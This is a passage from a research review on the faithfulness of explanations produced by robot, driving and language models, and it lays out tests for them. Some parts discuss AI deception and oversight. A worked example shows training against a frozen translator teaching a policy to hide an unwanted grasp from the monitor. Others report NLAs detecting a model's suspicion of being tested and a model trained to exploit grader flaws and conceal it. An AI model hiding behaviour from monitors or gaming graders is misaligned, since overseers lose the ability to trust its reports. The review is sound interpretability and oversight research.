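The evidence from driving points the other way. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) describes giving driving models contradictory reasons to brake hard, turn or accelerate in the same scene. The models drove nearly the same path each time, as long as they had the camera image or a record of the car's recent motion. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that removing the written reasoning had little effect on driving plans, while removing information about the car's motion and route had a large effect. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) argues, however, that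 comparing models trained with and without reasoning can't show whether a particular model's path depends on what its text means. Testing that requires editing the text while keeping the model and the scene the same.

Reasoning text can also improve a robot that doesn't read it. In *TacitVLA*, Lu, You and colleagues (2026) trained the same networks in three ways. One version writes its reasoning and reads it before acting. TacitVLA learns to write the same text, but its action network can't read that text. The third version never trains on reasoning.

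| Test | Reads its reasoning | TacitVLA | No reasoning in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 52.3% | 52.5% | 46.4% |
| Robot arm in altered scenes | 73.5% | 72.9% | 67.6% |
| Pressing a button a set number of times | 73.3% | 74.3% | 7.7% |

In the driving and robot-arm tests, the benefit came from learning to write the text, which improved the network's internal representation. TacitVLA doesn't need to generate text when it performs these tasks. A designer could have it write the text for passengers, but the text could not have caused the action it accompanies.

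In the button task, however, the robot's only record of how many times it has pressed the button is a written list of the subtasks it has attempted. TacitVLA can't read the entry it is currently writing, but it does read the earlier ones, so an engineer who reads the list is reading a memory that the robot uses. On three other memory tasks, where the list mattered less, the version without the list did about as well as the others.

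### Rewarding a driving model for consistent reasons

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning *functional* if it improves the robot's decisions and *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the action. Their driving model describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names it, and then outputs 24 points along its planned path.

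Their strict definition, *mechanistic faithfulness*, requires each step to affect the path only through the steps that follow it. If someone replaced "lane keeping" with "turn right", the path would have to turn right, whatever the camera showed. A working planner could hardly meet this standard in full, because the words "turn right" don't specify where the kerb is and the path must also depend on the image.

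Testing every step by replacing it would be impractical during training, so Foutter and colleagues use a weaker standard, *behavioural faithfulness*. It requires that five pairs be consistent:

1. the camera image and the description of the scene
2. the description and the justification
3. the justification and the named manoeuvre
4. the named manoeuvre and the path
5. the justification and the path

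They prove that a mechanistically faithful model passes all five checks. But a model that passes all five isn't necessarily mechanistically faithful, because it can write consistent text and compute its path in some other way.

The proof assumes that when one step produces the next, the two also make sense together, but this can fail when a model reasons badly. Suppose a model mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian and brakes. "There is a pedestrian ahead" would faithfully report the model's mistake, but it would fail the check against the camera image. Training on these checks would therefore discourage reports of such mistakes, which an accident investigator would need.

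Pinocchio, the critic that applies the checks, is a small VLM trained on the judgments of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's judgments matched the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95% of cases, depending on the check. For each check, the driving model's reward includes ln c, where c is the probability the critic assigns to "consistent". The reward also penalises distance from the path an expert drove.

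The table shows results for about 20,000 scenes in Germany, after training on scenes in the United States.

| Training | All five pairs consistent | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations only | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Reward for an accurate path | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Reward for reasoning that matches the expert's | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| Reward from Pinocchio and for an accurate path | 61.4% | 4.32 |

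Pinocchio made the text more consistent, but its path error was about 4% higher than that of the most accurate version. Gemini judged these results, and Pinocchio had been trained on Gemini's judgments, so some of the improvement may come from learning to write what Gemini accepts.

To test responses to rare events, Foutter and colleagues had Gemini edit hazards such as a fire, an oncoming car or a falling cyclist into 66 driving scenes. A model succeeded if its text and its path both responded to the hazard and the text gave the hazard as the reason. The model trained with Pinocchio succeeded in 7.6% of scenes, and Alpamayo 1.5, a larger driving model from Nvidia, succeeded in 4.6%. The reported 1.6-fold gain comes from this difference, which is about five scenes against three.

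The separate scores show that the Pinocchio-trained model's path responded to the hazard in 31.8% of scenes, or about 21. In roughly 16 of those, the text either missed the hazard or didn't connect it with the car's response. Even after training for consistency, the model apparently reacted to something its stated reasoning left out. Gemini also judged this test, and Foutter and colleagues treat the results only as an indication of how robust the reasoning is.

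### Choosing actions that fit the plan

*Do What You Say* keeps the robot's text fixed and changes its actions to match. Wu and colleagues call the text faithful if the robot's actions are expected to bring about the outcomes it describes. Under this definition, the text describes what the actions should achieve, not why the robot chose them. In familiar tasks, the robot's written plans were always right and most failures came from its movements, so it made sense to make the movements follow the plan.

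The robot tries ten action sequences in simulation and carries out the first one that GPT-4o judges to fit the plan. When the camera angle and background changed, the robot still succeeded in 45% of trials, at least 17 percentage points more than any alternative.

As in FOREWARN, the text helps choose the action, since a different sequence would pass if the plan were different. But GPT-4o receives only the first and last images, so if the cup robot wrote "pick up the mug", a sequence in which it dips its fingers in the guest's water on the way could still pass.

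### Who is trained on what

These systems differ in which network training can change, and what it rewards.

| Arrangement | What favours accuracy | What favours pleasing text | Could the agent come to represent things in ways the translator misses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A translator learns to describe a frozen agent | Labels that depend on the agent's state or on experiments | Labels or ratings from observers | The translator may miss things from the start, but the agent can't change in response |
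| One network learns to act and to write | Errors in the text push the labelled facts into the shared state | Labels from observers | Yes, if acting on unlabelled information helps with the task |
| An agent earns reward for its explanations | Whatever the grader can verify | The grader's approval is part of the reward | Yes, by writing acceptable text and acting for other reasons |
| An agent trains against a translator's output | The translator's original training, while the agent's states still resemble those it learned from | The agent gains when the translation looks good | Yes, and training can directly reward it |

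Experiments support only parts of this table. It follows from the design that a frozen agent can't adapt to its translator. Lampinen and colleagues measured how training on explanations changed what a shared network relied on, and Lu and colleagues measured how little the action may need the finished text. Foutter and colleagues measured consistency for rewarded explanations. The claim that such a model could bypass its own text rests on argument, though the hazard scenes make it more credible.

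The danger in the last row is also an argument, but the mechanism is simple. Suppose a designer wants the cup robot to stop reaching inside the mug, and trains it to minimise

task error + μ · p

where p is the probability that a frozen translator describes the plan as an interior grasp, and μ sets the size of the penalty. Two numbers in the robot's latent state, z₁ and z₂, are both 1 when the plan is an interior grasp and 0 otherwise. The translator has learned to read z₁, with p = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − 4z₁)), while the policy reads z₂. (The numbers are invented.)

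1. At first, z₁ and z₂ are both 1, so p is 0.88 and the penalty is high.
2. Lowering z₁ reduces the penalty. Changing z₂ doesn't, because the translator never reads it.
3. Training lowers z₁ to 0, and p falls to 0.12.
4. The policy still reads z₂ = 1, so the gripper still goes into the water. The translation no longer mentions it.

If the policy had also read z₁, the same training would have changed the grasp, as the designer intended. So the penalty might work, but a good translation afterwards can't show that it did. A new translator trained on the altered states could detect z₂. If the designer then added that translator's output to the penalty, training would alter z₂ as well, and the robot might learn to encode the information somewhere else.

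Barker and Leonetti rewarded policies through Somniloquy's translations, but their experiment doesn't test this route. Their world model was frozen, so a policy could seek out different states but couldn't change how the model encoded them.

### The case for self-explanation

The strongest quantitative evidence for self-explanation comes from language models. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the results of experiments on a model. In one experiment, they replaced some of the model's activations with activations from a different sentence and recorded whether its answer changed, and to what. In another, they gave the model a multiple-choice question with a hint, then removed the hint and recorded the new answer.

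They compared a copy of the model with a different model given the same training. The table shows how often the prediction was exactly right.

| Experiment | Model under study | Copy of that model | The other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing activations | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Replacing activations | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Removing a hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% |

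Each model's own copy predicted it best, so the advantage didn't come simply from one of the two being more capable. The hint results are particularly encouraging because natural language autoencoders failed to report this kind of influence. Before training, Qwen's predictions about its own hints were exactly right only 8.9% of the time, and it rarely predicted that removing a hint would change its answer. Much of the improvement probably came from the labels, which recorded how the hint affected the answer rather than what an observer found convincing.

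The advantage doesn't seem limited to models explaining themselves. When Li and colleagues had models describe what individual features of Llama-3.1-8B respond to, its close relative Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 and a copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 when its adapter was first trained to match the two models' activations. The advantage therefore seems to come from similar internals. A copy may also answer partly by working out what it would do itself. When Li and colleagues withheld the replacement activations from Qwen's copy, it still predicted 59.9% of the outcomes.

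They kept the model under study frozen and trained only the copy. In this report's terms, the best evidence for self-explanation therefore comes from a separate translator that started as a copy of the agent. This evidence doesn't show that an agent would stay accurate if its explanations were part of its own training.

Another argument for self-explanation is that a robot can use its own text to do its task, as with the list of button presses. A robot can't easily omit a count from its text if it keeps that count nowhere else. Korbak and colleagues make the same argument about language models that need written reasoning for hard problems. The argument applies only where the robot needs the text, and a car that can see the road may rarely need it.

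### The case for a separate translator

A separate translator can make errors that the agent has no incentive to preserve. An engineer can train several translators on the same frozen agent, with different designs and labels, and examine the cases where they disagree. In Dingeto's experiments, a newly trained reconstructor exposed private codes, which offers some support for this kind of independence.

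Keeping the translator separate from the agent also has drawbacks. A frozen agent may never have encoded the fact an engineer wants, as with the plain agent and the red chair. A translator built from an unrelated language model can be very poor at translating another network's vectors. And if engineers update the agent, its latent states may change enough to make the translator unreliable.

Training a copy avoids the second of these problems. An engineer could freeze a VLA model, edit its internal state in many scenes, record how its actions change, and train a copy to predict those changes in words. If nobody uses the copy's output to reward the original, training doesn't push the original to hide anything from the copy. No one has yet reported doing this with a robot. It would also be harder with an agent like DreamerV3, which can't write, so a copy would need a language model attached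 before it could learn to explain the original.

Li and colleagues warn, however, that more accurate self-descriptions could lead people to trust a model too much. They argue that when the stakes are high, someone should always check the descriptions with experiments on the model itself.

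## Which tests of faithfulness the cases pass

Most researchers who build translators for robots and game-playing agents report how often the text matches what happened. A translator can score well on this test without using the latent state.

### A narrator that always gives the usual answer

In a made-up example, the cup robot's world model simulates 100 grasps. The gripper ends up on the handle in 80 of these rollouts and on the rim in 20. One narrator writes "handle" every time, while another reads the latent states imperfectly.

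| | Always writes "handle" | Reads the states |
|---|---|---|
| Handle grasps described correctly | 80 of 80 | 61 of 80 |
| Rim grasps described correctly | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 76% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 76% |

The narrator that ignores the states ranks first on overall accuracy, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two kinds of grasp, is at the level of guessing. The overall ranking also depends on how common rim grasps are, and the narrator that reads the states would come first if they made up more than about 24% of the rollouts.

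Scoring the text against real outcomes widens the gap. Suppose all 80 handle predictions come true, but in 8 of the 20 imagined rim grasps the real gripper closes on the handle. The narrator that always writes "handle" now scores 88. The other narrator correctly reports 6 of the 8 mistaken predictions and loses a point for each, so it scores 72.

Even the better narrator, if it always writes either "handle" or "rim", is right about the prediction in only 15 of the 34 cases where it writes "rim". An engineer who reads "rim" therefore has reason to inspect the plan more closely.

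Li and colleagues found something similar in language models. They trained a model on biographies of invented people whose countries and tastes matched what their names suggested. A second model, trained to answer questions about activations, used the first model's activations to name the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new model on them, accuracy fell to 3%. The question-answering model's answers now fitted the original attributes better than the shuffled ones, so it had probably been relying on the names.

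### Six tests

A *baseline without the latent state* answers the same questions from the translator's other inputs, such as the task description or the planned actions. If the translator scores clearly higher, the state contributed information, but this result means less when the baseline received little. For example, SimCore's state scored higher than an agent that saw only blank images. This shows that the state contained facts about the room, but a photograph would have contained the same facts. To show that a text reports what the agent expects, a researcher should give the baseline everything the agent has observed.

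A further experiment by Li and colleagues shows why. They trained a network to rebuild the input text from a model's activations, then had an ordinary language model answer questions from the rebuilt text alone. The language model matched or beat the model that read activations on four of six kinds of question. A robot's translator might likewise recover the camera image from the latent state and just caption it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably score highly on all five of their tests of how informative the descriptions are. They use those tests only to compare natural language autoencoders (NLAs) with one another.

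*Swapping in another episode's latent state*, with all other inputs unchanged, tests whether the text depends on the state. If the state is the only input that varies, a score above the best constant answer already shows that it does. The swap matters more for a translator like DILLO, which also receives the planned actions. *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026) reports such a test on a robot policy that produces latent vectors before it moves. A decoder uses these vectors to predict the content and depth of the coming scene. When the vectors were swapped but the current image was kept, the decoder predicted the wrong changes and its errors increased. The decoder doesn't produce text, but the same test would work on narrations. As in the vault example, a human simulator would also pass.

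*Cases that the agent predicts wrongly* distinguish a translator that reports the prediction from one that reports the world. In the example above, these are the 8 grasps that the agent imagined at the rim but that ended at the handle. A pass shows that the text follows the agent's mistakes, but not that the agent acted on them. It is hard to find out what the agent predicted without relying on the translator.

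Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this difficulty when they used NLA descriptions to detect whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. Nobody can observe that suspicion directly, so they changed things that should raise or lower it and checked whether the descriptions followed:

- They compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use. The descriptions indicated suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the evaluations, including 7 where the model never mentioned a test in its own writing. In ordinary coding sessions the figure was 2 out of 50, and both of those conversations were about designing evaluations.
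- They added or subtracted a vector associated with being tested. On six evaluations, the rate of suspicion in the descriptions rose or fell accordingly.
- They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic. The rate fell or stayed the same on all of them, though some of the differences were within noise.

These results show that the descriptions change in the expected direction, but not that the rates are accurate. On one evaluation, the descriptions indicated suspicion less often than the model's own writing did. An experimenter working with a robot could run a similar test by training a world model on videos of slippery mugs and checking whether the narrations begin to mention slipping, even when the real mug is dry.

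*Rebuilding the latent state from the text* tests whether the text contains enough information to identify the state. As Šekrst and Geld and Dingeto argue, it doesn't show that the individual claims are true. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard training makes descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds more and more unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims, so the increase may depend on the models or on how researchers count the claims.

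Part of the problem is that the reconstructor has to predict a single vector. Suppose one description implies that the gripper is at the left or right edge of a square table, and another implies that it is at the near or far edge. The best single prediction is the centre in both cases, with the same average error, so both descriptions get the same reward. Lek and colleagues use a training signal that can distinguish such sets of possibilities. On three families of models, this signal kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

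*Editing the text and returning the result to the agent* tests whether behaviour changes in the way the new words imply. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty", adding the resulting vector increased the rate of odd numbers more than adding a random vector did. This is good evidence that the edit affected something specific. But passing this test doesn't prove that the original sentence described the state correctly, since the vector might have the same effect on a state that the sentence misdescribes. Applying the same edit to such states would be a useful control.

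A failed edit is hard to interpret because editing the wrong layer could make a true description look irrelevant. Replacing the whole activation had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA for the layer where earlier researchers had located the rhyme planning.

*Removing the described content and watching the action* is the most direct way to test whether the agent relied on that content. For "the gripper holds the handle", an experimenter would find the part of the latent state that the narrator uses to describe the handle and set it to an average value. After confirming that the narration no longer mentions a handle, the experimenter would check whether the robot picks another plan. If the plan doesn't change, the policy may not use that content, or it may get the same information from elsewhere in the state.

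This test also needs a control that removes other content of similar size, because any large disruption can change an action. *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026) replaced the codes a robot policy uses to choose its movements with random ones, and the predicted arm movements changed by 133% of their average size. This suggests that the codes as a whole matter, but doesn't show which of their content matters. Running the policy with less precise arithmetic changed 74% of the codes and moved the actions by 60%. But the lower precision also affected the network that turns codes into movements, so some of that change may not have come from the codes. The paper recommends swapping the codes while keeping that network and its precision fixed. The check covered only one version of the policy and one instruction.

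### The cases against the tests

The table leaves out the vault example because its translator is hypothetical. "Not run" means the main experiments don't include the test, and "partly" means they come close to running it or give a mixed result.

| Case | Baseline without the state | Another episode's state | Wrong predictions | Rebuilding the state | Editing the text | Removing the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
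| *Translating Neuralese* | Passed | Passed | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Questions to SimCore | Passed | Passed | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| GPT-4o captions of FOREWARN's decoded frames | Failed | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| FOREWARN | Passed | Passed | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Text-To-Concept | Not run | Passed | Not run | Not run | Not run | Failed |
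| Lampinen and colleagues' explanations | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| STRAT | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Kim and colleagues' driving explanations | Partly | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Frogger rationales | Failed | Failed | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Foutter and colleagues' driving model | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
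| NLAs for language models | Passed | Partly | Partly | Passed | Partly | Partly |

Some of these results follow from a system's design. The Frogger rationales fail two tests because their generator never receives anything the agent computed. Four cases pass the swap test because the translator scores above chance and the vector is its only relevant input that varies. In the driving game of *Translating Neuralese*, the translator scores only slightly above chance.

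FOREWARN's pass is more convincing. The baseline, which has no world model, was trained on the same narrations, so it could have learned to give the most common answer every time. It was right only 37% of the time, so that strategy probably wouldn't do much better, and FOREWARN's 82% can't come from a narrator that always writes "handle". GPT-4o's captions of the decoded frames didn't beat the baseline, but GPT-4o wasn't trained on the narrations.

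Text-To-Concept failed an easier version of the test in the last column, in which the experimenters removed the named regions from the photograph rather than from the classifier's features. Lampinen and colleagues showed that training on explanations changes what agents rely on, but they compared different agents, whereas all six tests concern a particular description of a particular agent's state.

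The best-tested translators describe language models, which already connect their activations to words. Even for these translators, the result in the last column is only partial. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues subtracted the vector associated with being tested, mentions of a test became rarer in both the NLA's descriptions and the model's own writing on three evaluations. That links the described content to what the model writes, but the experiment didn't isolate the effect of any one sentence in a description.

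For agents that don't work in language, researchers have mostly measured how accurately translations describe the world, sometimes against a baseline. They haven't tested any of the table's translators for such agents with a set of wrong predictions, a reconstructor or an edited description. The closest test is in *Translating Neuralese*, which translated human drivers' messages into vectors for an agent. The agent earned more reward with these translations than with random ones, so the translated vectors influenced its driving. But nobody changed "going north" to "going south" and checked whether the other car yielded.

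The effort required explains only some of the missing tests. Rebuilding a world model's state from text requires a second network, and collecting wrong predictions takes many rollouts. But captioning frames from the wrong rollout, or giving DILLO another episode's latent state, requires only another run of a finished system.

### A robot that encodes the request and reaches for something else

The missing removal tests matter more because policies don't always act on what their states contain. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured one such case in *Encoded but Not in Control*. A simulated robot arm faces six objects and receives an instruction such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". The experimenters kept the scene and the robot's starting position fixed and replaced "ketchup" in the instruction with the name of another visible, reachable object, such as the milk. They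 tested four policies in simulation and two of them on real robots. The table shows which object each policy went for.

| Policy | Setting | Requested object | Original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

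The researchers then trained linear probes on the hidden states of π0.5 and GR00T at the words of the instruction. On test examples, the probes identified the requested object almost perfectly. A translator reading these states could therefore write "the target is the milk" while the arm reached for the ketchup. The translator would pass the swap test, since its text would change with the state, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know what the robot was about to do.

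The policies were at least somewhat sensitive to language. When a random sentence replaced the instruction, π0.5's success at the original tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. On another set of tasks, which differ in their goals, it fell from 98.0% to 11.7%. Jiang and colleagues note that robot datasets often pair a scene with the same target repeatedly, so a policy can learn to infer the task from the scene. The instruction contributed about a quarter of the input to π0.5's actions in these simulations and a tenth on the real robot, by a measure based on attention.

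This is strong evidence that a policy can encode a fact and still act against it, but it isn't a removal test. Jiang and colleagues changed the instruction and left the latent states alone, and they don't claim to have found the causal mechanism. The probes' success is also unsurprising, because they read the states at the instruction's own words, where the name of the requested object was an input. The policy may never have represented the milk as its goal. No one has measured this gap between encoding and action for a predicted grasp in a world model's state, where it could be larger or smaller.

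### Beyond the reach of the tests

A result applies only to the state the experimenters tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the systems that grade chatbots, and to hide that it was doing so. NLA outputs for a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned the motive to exploit these flaws, while outputs for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned some of the resulting habits but not the motive. Bazzani and Mossing have since extended NLAs to combine several layers and positions, which should make such omissions less likely.

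The tests also can't distinguish between descriptions that agree in every case the experimenters try. If every mug in the lab has its handle on the right, "holds the handle" and "holds the right side" will pass or fail together. Turning a mug around would separate them, but someone has to think of doing it. Experimenters also have to put each alternative into words themselves, so they may leave out a feature that the agent uses but people have never noticed.

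Some content may have no words for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model with a hidden trigger might be unable to put the trigger into words, even if other methods can detect it. Latent states that never had any connection to language seem more likely to contain such content. Suppose a robot's state encodes a pattern of finger pressure over half a second that usually precedes a slip. "The grip is unsteady" would be true, but it would also describe many other patterns. A poor reconstruction score could show that the description left something out, but not what it was or whether it mattered. A designer could name the pattern, but people would have to learn what the name meant from examples of grasps that slipped.
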